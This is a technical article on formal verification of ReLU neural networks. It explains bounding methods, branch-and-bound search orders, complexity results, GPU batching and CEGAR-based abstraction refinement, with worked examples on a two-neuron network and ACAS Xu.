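# Search order and abstraction refinement in neural network verification

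## Robustness queries and the search tree

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a trained network gives an acceptable output on every input in some set. Testing cannot establish this, because the inputs form a continuum and each test covers a single point. A classifier that does well on its test data can still change its answer when someone alters an input very slightly. A verifier takes a network and a property and returns either a proof that the property holds or a counterexample, which is an input that violates the property.

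Most verifiers that can settle every case start by bounding the network's output over the whole input set. If the bound is too loose to decide the query, they split the problem in two and bound each part. Repeated splits produce a tree of smaller problems. Researchers disagree about how to search this tree. Some strategies search depth-first and others level by level. Others start from a coarse abstraction of the network and refine it (CEGAR, counterexample-guided abstraction refinement), start from one concrete run and generalise it (EGO, execution-guided over-approximation), or look first where a counterexample seems most likely. All of these strategies share the same query, kinds of bound and basic loop.

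### The query and the possible answers

A ReLU network alternates two operations. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's values and then applies ReLU(z) = max(0, z) to each sum. A neuron is active when its sum z is positive and inactive otherwise. A classifier built this way produces a score f_i(x) for each class i and picks the class with the highest score. A robustness query asks whether every input within distance ε of a given input x0 keeps the class c that the network assigns to x0:

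for all x: if ‖x − x0‖∞ ≤ ε, then f_c(x) > f_j(x) for every class j ≠ c.

The norm ‖·‖∞ measures the largest change in any single coordinate, so the allowed inputs form a box. Other distances are possible, but this one is common because a few linear inequalities describe the box. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write the robustness query as an input set and an output set that must contain every resulting output. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, show that a few extra layers can combine all the comparisons between classes into one number, whose sign determines whether the property holds.

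A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as true, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time. (Liu and colleagues list termination as a separate requirement.) Soundness is comparatively easy to achieve. A verifier can compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every output the network can produce and possibly others. If every output in that set is acceptable, the property holds.

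If the over-approximation contains an unacceptable output, the real network may produce that output, or the over-approximation may have introduced it. In the second case, the violation is called a spurious counterexample. Running the real network once on the suspect input distinguishes the two cases, but a spurious counterexample leaves the property undecided. Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, describe CEGAR as using each spurious counterexample to build the next, finer model.

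### Interval bounds and the triangle

A network with two inputs and two ReLU neurons is small enough to check by hand:

z1 = x1 + x2
z2 = x1 − x2
y = ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2), with x1 and x2 in [−1, 1].

The property is "y is below 2.5". This is a robustness query with x0 = (0, 0) and ε = 1 if the correct class has a constant score of 2.5 and y is the score of its only rival. The value of y is 2·x1 where both neurons are active, x1 + x2 or x1 − x2 where only one is, and 0 where neither is. The property is true because none of these exceeds 2 on the box, and y equals 2 at every point with x1 = 1.

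Interval arithmetic bounds y with the least computation. It carries a lower and an upper limit for each neuron forward through the layers. The upper limit of a weighted sum uses the upper limit of each input with a positive weight and the lower limit of each input with a negative weight, and the lower limit does the reverse. ReLU then turns a range [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. Here z1 and z2 both range over [−2, 2] and each ReLU over [0, 2], so the upper bound on y is 4. This is twice the true maximum because interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as if they had separate inputs, although z1 reaches 2 only at (1, 1) and z2 only at (1, −1).

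The triangle relaxation does better. The graph of ReLU has a kink at zero, and a linear program cannot represent a kink. For a neuron whose input range [l, u] straddles zero, the relaxation replaces the exact output with any value a that satisfies

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, and a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The last inequality bounds the ReLU above by the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u), and the three inequalities together enclose its graph in a triangle. The error is greatest at z = 0, where the line's height is −ul/(u − l). A neuron whose range lies entirely on one side of zero needs no relaxation, since its ReLU is already linear there. Relaxing every undecided neuron in this way turns the network into a set of linear inequalities, and a linear-programming solver can maximise y over them exactly. The solver needs l and u for each neuron beforehand, as *Fast and Complete* (2020) points out. Interval arithmetic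 gives initial bounds, and solving further linear programs layer by layer can tighten them.

In the example, l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper line is (z + 2)/2. Adding the lines for the two neurons gives (z1 + z2)/2 + 2 = x1 + 2, whose maximum of 3 still exceeds 2.5. Every point with x1 = 1 attains this maximum, so the solver might return (1, 0), where the upper line gives each neuron an output of 1.5. The real network outputs 1 + 1 = 2 there, so this counterexample would be spurious.

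*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a verifier of the same name whose relaxation caps a at the constant u instead of using the slanted line. Bunel and colleagues note this when they compare it with the triangle, which they credit to Planet, another 2017 verifier. On the two-neuron network, the flat cap gives 4, the same bound as intervals.

The triangle is the tightest convex shape for a single neuron, so anything tighter has to constrain several neurons jointly. On this network, the inequality a1 + a2 ≤ x1 + 1 holds across the whole box, since y is convex and equals x1 + 1 at all four corners. Adding it would prove the property immediately, with a bound of 2. Because such constraints take more computation, Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, generate them only for a small, heuristically chosen subset of neurons.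 On robustness queries for handwritten-digit classifiers, their version of the verifier Marabou solved 49% more queries than the base version, with a 17% reduction in runtime. The precision of an analysis can therefore range from intervals to an exact treatment, with intermediate levels between them.

### Splits and the branch-and-bound loop

When a bound is inconclusive, the verifier can split the query into two smaller parts, called subproblems, and keep splitting those in two until their bounds are conclusive. There are two kinds of split.

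The first cuts an input range. In the example, cutting x1 at 0 gives two halves, one with x1 in [−1, 0] and the other with x1 in [0, 1]. On the second half, z1 and z2 both range over [−1, 2], the upper line becomes 2(z + 1)/3, and the bound on y drops from 3 to 8/3. On the first half, the bound drops to 4/3, well below 2.5. Both bounds improve because a smaller box narrows the neuron ranges, which makes the triangles thinner.

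The other kind of split fixes the state of a neuron. One half adds the constraint z ≤ 0, which makes the ReLU output 0, and the other adds z ≥ 0, which makes the output z. Neither half then needs the triangle relaxation for that neuron. Fixing states can produce contradictory combinations, which make the linear program infeasible, and the verifier discards them.

Branch and bound is the loop that alternates these splits with bound calls, a bound call being one run of the over-approximating analysis on one subproblem. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, showed that several verifiers with quite different origins were instances of it. For a property of the form "y is below t" the loop looks like this:

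```
frontier ← { the whole query }
while frontier is not empty:
    S ← remove one subproblem from frontier      # CHOICE 1: which to visit
    (bound, x) ← bound_call(S)                   # CHOICE 3: how coarsely to analyse
    if S is infeasible or bound < t:
        continue                                 # the property holds on S
    if the real network gives y ≥ t at x:
        return FALSE with counterexample x
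    (S1, S2) ← split(S)                          # CHOICE 2: where to split
    add S1 and S2 to frontier
return TRUE
```

The frontier holds the subproblems that have been created but not yet examined. Bunel and colleagues call the marked choices the search strategy, the branching rule and the bounding method. A designer can change any one of them without changing the others. Their version of the loop computes each subproblem's bound when the subproblem enters the frontier, so the bound is available for choosing which subproblem to examine next.

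The search strategy had received the least attention by 2019. A paper from that year reported that the verifiers Reluplex, Planet, ReluVal and Neurify worked through the remaining subproblems with no apparent rule of priority. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) describes a successor that takes subproblems from the frontier in batches, rather than one at a time, to keep a graphics processor busy.

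The loop is sound because the subproblems together always cover the original query and each discarded one contains no violation. It also turns an incomplete analysis into a complete one. With neuron splits, this is because a network with n ReLU neurons has at most n states to fix, after which the network is linear on the subproblem and the linear program is exact.

### The five-node tree

Run on the two-neuron network with the triangle relaxation and neuron splits, the loop produces this tree:

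| Node | Neuron states fixed | Upper bound on y | Attained at | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (root) | none | 3 | (1, 0) | fails; split on neuron 1 |
| 2 | neuron 1 inactive | 2 | (1, −1) | proved |
| 3 | neuron 1 active | 3 | (1, 1) | fails; split on neuron 2 |
| 4 | neuron 1 active, neuron 2 inactive | 2 | (1, 1) | proved |
| 5 | both active | 2 | (1, 0) | proved |

At node 2 the first neuron contributes nothing, and the line for the second, (z2 + 2)/2, is at most 2. Node 3 shows that a split does not always help. The first neuron is exact there and contributes x1 + x2, but z2 still ranges over [−2, 2], so the bound is x1 + x2 + (x1 − x2 + 2)/2, which reaches 3 at (1, 1). This is the same maximum as before the split, although the spurious counterexample is at a different point. Fixing the second neuron as well makes y equal to x1 + x2 at node 4 and 2·x1 at node 5, and neither exceeds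 2.

The proof takes five bound calls, two of which fail. Exact path enumeration splits on every undecided neuron and so needs no over-approximation, but it would end in four leaves instead of three. This tree omits the subtree under node 2 because one bound, though loose, was sufficient. On a network with hundreds of neurons, the same effect can remove nearly the whole tree.

Input splits also prove this property. After the cut at x1 = 0, only the half with x1 in [0, 1] remains open, and a second cut at x1 = 1/2 closes it with bounds of 1.8 and 2.4, again in five nodes. If the property becomes "y is at most 2", which is still true, the tree in the table proves it without further splits, but input splits never can. Any box that has the corner (1, 1) contains points on both sides of z2 = 0, so its triangle bound stays slightly above 2 however small the box becomes.

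### Star sets

Many verifiers that follow sets of values through a network layer by layer store those sets as star sets. In *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation*, Antal, Masara and Ábrahám (2023) define a star by a centre c, a matrix V whose columns are the generators, and linear constraints Cα ≤ d on the coefficients α. The star contains all points c + Vα for which α meets the constraints.

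Linear layers and half-space cuts are both exact on a star. A linear layer with weights W and bias b maps the centre c to Wc + b and the generators V to WV, and leaves the constraints unchanged. Cutting the star with the half-space hᵀx ≤ g adds the constraint (hᵀV)α ≤ g − hᵀc. A verifier can therefore handle a ReLU neuron that is undecided on the star exactly, by cutting the star at z = 0 and carrying both resulting stars forward, which is a neuron split. It can also approximate the neuron by keeping a single star and adding one new coefficient with the three triangle inequalities.

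The example's input box is a star with centre (0, 0), generators (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both coefficients in [−1, 1]. After the first layer the generators are (1, 1) and (1, −1), so the star is a diamond in the plane of z1 and z2 with corners at (±2, 0) and (0, ±2). The diamond excludes the point (2, 2), which interval arithmetic wrongly included. Treating both neurons exactly splits the diamond into four pieces, one in each quadrant, and y is at most 2 on each piece. However, Antal and colleagues say that the number of stars in the exact method grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

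### How bad the worst case is

No refinement of the loop can remove that growth altogether, because the search for a counterexample is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, and NP-complete if it is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP. Katz and colleagues published a proof for ReLU networks in 2017. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) found and repaired flaws in both halves of that proof.

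Sälzer and Lange repair the first half of the original proof by using the neurons' on/off pattern as the certificate instead of the counterexample. A counterexample is a real-valued input that might need too many digits to write down, and the original proof gave no limit on their number. Once the pattern is known, the remaining problem is a linear program, which is solvable in polynomial time. Networks with a bounded number of ReLU neurons can therefore be verified in polynomial time, and the difficulty lies in choosing the neuron states.

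The hardness proof encodes Boolean formulas as networks. On [0, 1], the expression ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½ equals zero only when x is 0 or 1, so two neurons and an output constraint can restrict an input to these two truth values. Further neurons compute each clause of the formula and count the true clauses. An algorithm that finds counterexamples for such networks would therefore solve Boolean satisfiability. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem remains hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

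Proving that no counterexample exists is the complementary problem, and it is coNP-hard, as *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) reports. If the property is false, the search can stop at the first counterexample it finds, but a proof that the property is true has to cover every part of the query. Unless NP equals coNP, some true properties have no short proof of any kind.

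In the worst case, a network with n ReLU neurons leads to 2ⁿ subproblems, and unless P equals NP, every combination of visiting order, splitting rule and relaxation takes superpolynomial time on some queries. Having few inputs helps somewhat, because a network with d inputs and at most m neurons in each of its h hidden layers has at most about mʰᵈ linear pieces, which can be far fewer than the possible on/off patterns. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, prove that listing those pieces one by one is essentially the best possible general method, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis (a standard conjecture that satisfiability needs exponential time).

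Adding a little random noise to a network's weights does not make exact verification easy in the worst case, so the hard cases do not all depend on weights that line up exactly. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) proves that even after Gaussian noise with standard deviation 2⁻¹¹ on every weight and bias, no sound and complete verifier has polynomial expected running time for every starting network, under the usual assumption that NP problems lack efficient randomised algorithms. The theorem does not imply that typical trained networks are hard to verify, so the comparison of search strategies still rests largely on experiment.

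### ACAS Xu

Many of those experiments use ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks from an early prototype of a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has five inputs (the distance to an intruding aircraft, two angles and two speeds), six hidden layers with 300 ReLU neurons in total, and five outputs that score the possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score. The networks replaced a 2-gigabyte lookup table with less than 3 megabytes of weights. They are tiny by present standards, but their properties concern real safety requirements.

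In the worst case, splitting on 300 neurons produces 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, subproblems. Reluplex needed far fewer in 2017. Katz and colleagues used it to check that the clear-of-conflict score stays below a fixed threshold when the intruder is distant and much slower. They completed proofs on 41 networks with about 1.5 million splits in total, some 37,000 per network, and timed out on four others. The deepest chain of nested splits averaged 47. They often found that splitting on about a tenth of the neurons settled all the rest.

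They also ran robustness queries on one of the networks, at five inputs and five radii. At one input, the proof took 6 seconds for a radius of 0.01 and 14,560 seconds for a radius of 0.1. At another, Reluplex found counterexamples at the three largest radii in 24 to 239 seconds, while the proof at the next smaller radius, 0.025, took 609 seconds. These times are now outdated. By 2019, Bunel and colleagues reported speed-ups of almost two orders of magnitude over earlier methods in some cases, and they found input splits highly effective on small networks with few inputs.

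## The case for depth-first and for breadth-first search

Reluplex's 2017 proofs on ACAS Xu built search trees that averaged roughly 74,000 nodes but only about 48 levels. Depth-first and breadth-first search would need very different amounts of memory on a tree of that shape. Depth-first search follows one branch to its end before starting another, so it would never hold more than about 48 waiting subproblems. Breadth-first search finishes each level before starting the next, so at some point it would hold at least 1,500, the average number of nodes per level.

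In the branch-and-bound loop, the two orders differ in a single line:

```
depth-first:    S ← remove the newest subproblem from frontier   # a stack
breadth-first:  S ← remove the oldest subproblem from frontier   # a queue
```

A search that uses a stack visits the two halves of the latest split next, whereas one that uses a queue first visits all the remaining nodes it created earlier. On the five-node tree of the two-neuron network, a queue gives the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. A stack gives the same order if the search visits node 2 before node 3; otherwise, it visits node 2 last.

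### The argument for going deep

A depth-first frontier holds at most d + 1 subproblems at depth d, while a breadth-first frontier can hold 2ᵈ. How much this matters depends on what the verifier stores for each subproblem. A list of fixed neuron states takes little memory, but a verifier that also keeps four-byte lower and upper bounds for each of 50,000 neurons needs 400 kilobytes per subproblem. At depth 20, that is about 8 megabytes for depth-first search and up to 420 gigabytes for breadth-first search.

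Depth-first search also moves between closely related problems. A child's linear program adds one constraint to its parent's, so a solver can start from the parent's solution and often needs only a few more steps. When the search backs out of the branch, it removes the constraint. Breadth-first search jumps between distant parts of the tree, so it must either save the solver's state with every subproblem or solve each one from scratch.

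Depth-first search can also help find counterexamples. Each split removes some over-approximation, so Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025) infer in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* that an apparent violation is more likely to be real the deeper it lies in the tree. Depth-first search reaches such a node after one bound call per level if it picks the right branches.

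### The argument for going level by level

If depth-first search picks the wrong branch, it has to search everything below that branch before it can try another. Breadth-first search finds any shallow violation before it spends time on deeper levels.

With input splits, the wrong branch may never end, as happens at the corner (1, 1) of the two-neuron network when the property is "y is at most 2". If a larger network behaved like this at one corner and had a real violation elsewhere, a depth-first search that kept choosing the half with the bad corner would never reach the violation, whereas a breadth-first search eventually reaches every node at finite depth. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* gives first-in-first-out selection, interval bounds and repeated bisection of the input as one combination that yields a complete verifier. Neuron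 splits avoid the problem because there are finitely many of them.

The level-by-level order also produces many independent subproblems at once, which suits parallel hardware.

### An invented tree of depth 10

An artificial example, with calculated rather than measured figures, illustrates the size of these effects. The search tree is a full binary tree of depth 10, with 2,047 nodes, of which 1,024 are leaves. Every bound call above the leaves is inconclusive, and the search examines one node at a time from left to right.

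Suppose the only violation the verifier can detect is at the first leaf. Depth-first search goes straight down and finds it on bound call 11. Breadth-first search first bounds all 1,023 nodes above the bottom level, so it finds the violation on call 1,024.

If the only detectable violation is instead at the last node of depth 3, breadth-first search reaches it on call 15. Depth-first search first searches the three subtrees to the left of the path to that node, which have 1,023, 511 and 255 nodes. Including the four nodes on the path, it takes 1,793 calls.

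No search can examine a node before its ancestors, so the minimum is 11 calls in the first case and 4 in the second. Neither depth-first nor breadth-first search uses information about where a violation might be, unlike Monte Carlo tree search and orders based on suspiciousness scores. Each finds a violation quickly when it lies in the part of the tree that the order searches first.

### Why the order cannot shorten a proof

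For a true property, the visiting order does not affect the number of bound calls if the result of each bound call and the choice of where to split depend only on the subproblem. Every order then examines the same nodes.

The proof first defines a tree T without reference to search order. Its root is the whole query. If the bound call on a node is inconclusive, the node's children are the two parts that the splitting rule produces. If the call proves the property there, the node has no children. Under the two conditions, exactly one tree fits this definition.

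The search examines nothing outside T. It starts at the root and adds a subproblem to the frontier only after a call on its parent is inconclusive.

The search has also examined every node in T by the time it finishes. Suppose it missed some, and take a missed node closest to the root. This node is not the root, so it has a parent, which the search examined. The call on the parent was inconclusive, so the node entered the frontier. A true property has no counterexample that could stop the loop early, so the loop ends only when the frontier is empty. The search must therefore have removed the node and examined it, a contradiction.

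Each node enters the frontier once, so the number of bound calls equals the number of nodes in T. The two-neuron proof takes five calls in any order, and the depth-10 tree takes 2,047 if the property is true. If T is infinite, no order completes the proof.

Fukuda and colleagues, who propose a new search order, acknowledge that when no counterexample exists, their method differs from ordinary branch and bound only in the order in which it visits nodes. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025), which presents the verifier Oliva, states that a new order preserves all the conditions for soundness and completeness.

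For a true property, search order can change how much memory the search needs, how many subproblems it can process together and how much work it can reuse from one call to the next. These affect the time per call, so a verifier may finish sooner in one order than in another. For a false property, order also determines how much of the tree the verifier searches before it stops.

The conditions allow a bound call to start from its parent's solution, because the path from the root determines that solution. But real tools break the conditions in small ways. MathWorks' *networkVerificationOptions*, which documents the MATLAB interface to the verifier α,β-CROWN, lists a setting that switches to a stronger bounding method after a given number of seconds. The result on a subproblem then depends on when the search reaches it. The page also lists deterministic algorithms as a slower option that is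 off by default, so repeated runs may not agree exactly even when the search order is the same.

### Batches on a graphics processor

Verifiers once favoured depth-first search partly because they solved linear programs one at a time on ordinary processors. In 2020, *Fast and Complete* replaced most of these linear programs with bound propagation, which carries linear upper and lower bounds through the layers. A graphics processor (GPU) can run bound propagation on many subproblems at once. The paper reported a speed-up of around 30 times over basic branch and bound with linear programs, to which both parallelism and better-optimised bounds contributed. Bound propagation does not detect some contradictory neuron states, so the method still needs an occasional linear program to remain complete.

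The batches have since become very large. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) say in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* that α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of subproblems at once. A search that examines one node at a time would leave most of the processor idle.

It does not follow that the frontier has to be a queue. A verifier can just as well take the newest 64 subproblems from a stack, bound them together and push all the children that remain open. On the depth-10 tree, with the leftmost nodes always on top of the stack, this gives:

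| Search | Nodes examined to find the first leaf | Nodes examined to find the last node at depth 3 | Largest frontier | Rounds for a full proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack, one at a time | 11 | 1,793 | 11 | 2,047 |
| Queue, one at a time | 1,024 | 15 | 1,024 | 2,047 |
| Stack, batches of 64 | 383 | 15 | 320 | 37 |
| Queue, batches of 64 | 1,087 | 15 | 1,024 | 37 |

A round is one batch, and the node counts include every node in the batch that contains the violation. The batched stack searches breadth-first for the first seven levels, because each of them fits into a single batch. Below that, it searches depth-first in batches of 64 nodes. It finds the violation at the first leaf in 11 rounds, the same as plain depth-first search, while the batched queue takes 22. A full proof takes 37 rounds with either, but the stack needs less than a third of the queue's memory. On this tree at least,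 batching removes the worst case of depth-first search and gives breadth-first search no advantage in parallelism.

A third option, which global optimisers use, is to fill each batch with the subproblems that have the worst bounds, meaning those furthest from being proved. *GEAR* (2026) describes a GPU solver for nonlinear optimisation that computes bounds by propagation, much as α,β-CROWN does. When minimising, the solver always takes the subproblems with the lowest lower bounds. It starts with a batch of two and doubles the batch size whenever the previous batch was full and it has reserved less than 45% of the device's memory. If memory runs out, it permanently halves the batch size. *PaNGEA* (2026), on integer programs, splits each batch evenly between the subproblems with the lowest lower bounds and those with the highest, to balance the search for a good solution against progress on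 the overall bound.

The benefit carries over to verification only in part. An optimiser discards a subproblem when its bound cannot beat the best solution so far, so finding a good solution early removes work later. A verifier compares every bound with a threshold that the property fixes in advance. Any subproblem that fails the comparison must be split, so by the argument above, taking the worst first saves no bound calls on a true property. It can still improve the partial result at a timeout, because the bound for the whole query is the worst bound in the frontier and improves only when the search works on that subproblem.

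### The orders that current verifiers use

Descriptions of α,β-CROWN's search order differ. Fukuda and colleagues, who name it as a tool built on branch and bound, describe the existing approach as "breadth-first" and "first come, first serve". Li and colleagues, who include members of its development team, give pseudocode for input splits that uses a stack and removes up to a full batch at each step. The pseudocode is better evidence of how the tool handles input splits, but the two descriptions differ little when batches are large. The default batch size in MathWorks' interface is 64. In an ACAS Xu example, MathWorks reproduces a configuration from the tool's developers with a batch size of 1,000, large enough to hold each of the first ten levels of a full binary tree in one batch. The list of options includes batch sizes, splitting heuristics and attacks, but no setting for the visiting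 order.

The attacks weaken one argument for breadth-first search. Before any branching, α,β-CROWN normally runs projected gradient descent, which starts from many candidate inputs and repeatedly moves each one towards a violation while keeping it inside the allowed set. If it finds no violation, the verifier makes one bound call on the whole query and then starts splitting. Many false properties therefore never reach the tree search. The ones that reach it have violations that gradient descent missed, and there is less reason to expect these to show up at a shallow node. Li and colleagues also describe a finer search for counterexamples on the subproblems during branching.

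The evidence for Marabou is less direct. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) built the method from *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* into Marabou. They present a general loop with a stack and note that a priority queue would give best-first search instead, but the loop is a scheme for any branch-and-bound verifier and does not establish Marabou's default. For parallel work, Marabou uses split-and-conquer. In the version that Elsaleh and colleagues tested, the verifier tries a query for a few seconds, cuts the widest input range in half if time runs out, and tries each half with a longer limit. Each subproblem is a whole verification run with its own search, so neither "depth-first" nor "breadth-first" fully describes the process.

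NeuralSAT comes from the tradition of SAT solvers, programs that decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (Duong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes its search as keeping a single current state and backtracking, which is depth-first search. The paper's extension, VeriStable, expands several states in parallel. It solved 12 times as many problems as NeuralSAT in the paper's experiments, but it also detected neurons whose activation status was already settled and occasionally restarted the search, so the 12-fold gain is little evidence of how much parallel expansion alone helped. NeuralSAT has remained a standard point of comparison, and the 2025 evaluation of Oliva included it.

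*The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the nnenum developers' own summary of their tool, which mentions star sets and several levels of abstraction but no visiting order. The report does show that teams in the July 2024 competition chose different hardware from a set of machines of equal cost. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT ran on a machine with a 24-gigabyte GPU, while Marabou and nnenum ran on one with 64 virtual processor cores and no GPU. Whether a stack of small batches or a stack of very large ones is reasonable therefore depends on the machine.

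### Searches that learn from proved subproblems

The order-independence argument fails when a verifier uses what it has proved on one subproblem to speed up another. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* that ordinary branch and bound, by contrast, stops splitting a branch once it has proved the property there and passes nothing on to other branches.

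Their method, BICCOS, which is now part of α,β-CROWN, turns each proved subproblem into a constraint on the remaining search. Suppose the verifier has shown that no violation exists with neurons 1 and 3 both inactive. Let zᵢ be 1 if neuron i is active and 0 if it is inactive. Any counterexample must then satisfy

z1 + z3 ≥ 1.

In the relaxed problem, the z values can be fractions, such as 0.4 and 0.4. The new constraint excludes that pair, so it can tighten a bound before the verifier has split on either neuron. In optimisation, such a constraint is called a cutting plane. Its counterpart in a SAT solver is a conflict clause, which records that a combination of decisions is impossible.

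However, the constraint as it stands is useless within the tree that produced it, because every other open subproblem already satisfies it. Each of them differs from the proved subproblem in the state of at least one split neuron. For example, if the search split on neuron 1 and then on neuron 3, the remaining subproblems have either neuron 1 active, or neuron 1 inactive and neuron 3 active. Both satisfy z1 + z3 ≥ 1.

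Zhou and colleagues therefore try to shorten the combination. If the proof needs only neuron 3 to be inactive, the constraint becomes z3 ≥ 1, which also removes half of the cases in which neuron 1 is active. They also build many shallow trees before the main search, because a combination that is redundant in its own tree may rule out new cases in another. They report finding hundreds of useful cuts and consistently solving more instances than other leading verifiers, including on image networks too large for earlier cutting-plane methods.

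Once a verifier has such shortened constraints, the order of visits can change the number of bound calls even for a true property, because the result on one subproblem depends on which others came before. This gives depth-first search an advantage that it lacks in the ordinary loop. In the depth-10 tree, it proves its first leaf after 11 calls and can apply the resulting constraint to nearly all of the remaining nodes. Breadth-first search proves nothing until call 1,024, after bounding every node above the leaves. The example is extreme because real searches prove many subproblems at shallower levels. None of these papers measures the effect of order separately. VeriStable also abandons its current tree at each restart while keeping the clauses it has learned, so its search no longer has a single fixed tree.

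Elsaleh and colleagues reuse conflicts, which are impossible combinations of neuron states, from one query to the next. A conflict found for one query also holds for any query on the same network with a smaller input set and the same forbidden outputs. For example, a conflict from a robustness query with radius 0.1 remains valid at radius 0.05, but one found at 0.05 may not be valid at 0.1. A SAT solver checks the inherited conflicts at each node and either rejects the node or deduces the states of more neurons.

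They tested conflict reuse on three tasks. In one, Marabou searched for the largest radius within which a handwritten-digit classifier's prediction stays the same, to within 0.001. Reuse cut the average time from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, a speed-up of 1.35 times, and raised the number of inputs solved from 160 to 185 out of 1,000. The second task came from training a stability certificate for a spacecraft-docking controller. Each query that timed out was split in two, and both halves reused its conflicts. This cut the average time from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds, a speed-up of 1.92 times. The larger gain fits the structure of the task, since every child query can reuse its parent's conflicts, whereas a search over radii moves up and down and can reuse conflicts only from larger radii.

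The third task was to find a small set of pixels sufficient to fix the classification of a traffic sign. Reuse reduced the average set only from 848.5 pixels to 844.2, although the search usually reached small sets sooner. For about the first 20 seconds, the search with reuse was sometimes slightly behind because recording conflicts takes time. The averages for the last two tasks exclude the cases in which reuse could not help, namely the 189 of 680 docking queries that needed no input splits and the 930 of 1,000 traffic-sign inputs that produced no conflicts to inherit. The average gain over all cases in either task would be smaller.

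## Refining from abstract to concrete

Depth-first and breadth-first search decide which subproblem a verifier examines next, but both make every bound call at the same level of detail. CEGAR varies the level of detail. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, argue that proving a property often requires little of a system's complexity, and that including all of it from the start only adds computation. A verifier should therefore begin with a coarse model and add detail only where a spurious counterexample shows it is needed.

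Clarke and colleagues introduced the method in 2000 for verifying hardware and software. An early version for neural networks followed in 2010. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) describes this version as enclosing each sigmoid activation in a set of rectangles and refining at an arbitrary place after each spurious counterexample. The 2010 version handled only networks with a few dozen neurons. Later designs use the counterexample to decide where to refine.

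### The loop and its guarantees

All of these designs follow the same loop:

```
A ← a coarse over-approximation of the network
repeat:
    (answer, x) ← verify(A, property)
    if answer is TRUE:
        return TRUE
    if the real network violates the property at x:
        return FALSE with counterexample x
    A ← refine(A, x)
```

The call to `verify` is usually a complete verifier with its own branch-and-bound loop. A single pass can therefore involve thousands of bound calls.

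The loop is sound because A covers everything the real network can do, so a property that holds for A also holds for the network. This requires every refinement to produce another over-approximation. An answer of "false" does not depend on A, since the verifier has run the real network on x and observed the violation.

The loop terminates if `verify` always terminates and a finite number of refinements turns A back into the original network. At that point no counterexample can be spurious, so the next answer is final. In the worst case, the loop takes longer than verifying the original network directly, because it runs `verify` on each coarser network it tries and then still has to solve the original problem.

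### Merging neurons

Elboher and colleagues abstract the network's structure. Their tool, which later papers call CEGAR-NN, replaces the network N with a smaller network N′ whose output is never lower than N's for the same input. A proof that N′ satisfies a property of the form "y is at most c" therefore also holds for N.

CEGAR-NN builds N′ by merging pairs of neurons in the same layer. A merge is safe only if the direction of each neuron's effect on the output is known. In an ordinary network, one neuron may raise the output along one path and lower it along another. CEGAR-NN therefore first splits each hidden neuron into copies, giving the positive outgoing weights to one copy and the negative ones to another. Then, working backwards from the output, it splits each copy again so that increasing a copy's value either always raises the output or always lowers it. The copies keep all the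 incoming weights of the original, so the new network computes the same function. Every hidden neuron then belongs to one of four classes, defined by the sign of its outgoing weights and the direction of its effect. The new network can be up to four times the size of the original.

Two neurons of the same class can then merge. If both push the output up, the merged neuron takes the larger of their two incoming weights from each neuron in the previous layer. If both push the output down, it takes the smaller. In either case, its outgoing weights are the sums of the original neurons' outgoing weights.

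Merging neurons that push the output up gives an over-approximation. The previous layer's values come from ReLUs, so they are never negative, and larger weights on them give a larger sum. The merged neuron's value v is therefore at least as large as the values v1 and v2 it replaces. If the original neurons had outgoing weights w1 and w2 to some neuron, that neuron now receives (w1 + w2)v instead of w1·v1 + w2·v2. This is equivalent to raising both original values to v, which cannot lower the output, so N′(x) ≥ N(x) for every x.

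The two-neuron network from earlier shows how much precision a merge can lose. Its inputs range over [−1, 1], so the argument about non-negative values does not apply until the inputs are shifted. With u1 = x1 + 1 and u2 = x2 + 1, the two sums become u1 + u2 − 2 and u1 − u2. Both neurons push y up with an outgoing weight of 1. Taking the larger of each pair of weights and biases gives

y′ = 2·ReLU(u1 + u2).

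This reaches 8 at the corner x = (1, 1), where the real output is 2. Plain interval arithmetic gave a bound of 4. The merge gives a looser bound because the two neurons have opposite weights on x2. Merging works best on neurons whose incoming weights are nearly equal.

### Deciding what to split again

A refinement takes one original neuron out of a merged group. CEGAR-NN chooses the neuron by comparing N and N′ on the spurious counterexample. For each original neuron, it multiplies the change in an incoming weight by the change in the neuron's value, then splits off the neuron with the largest product.

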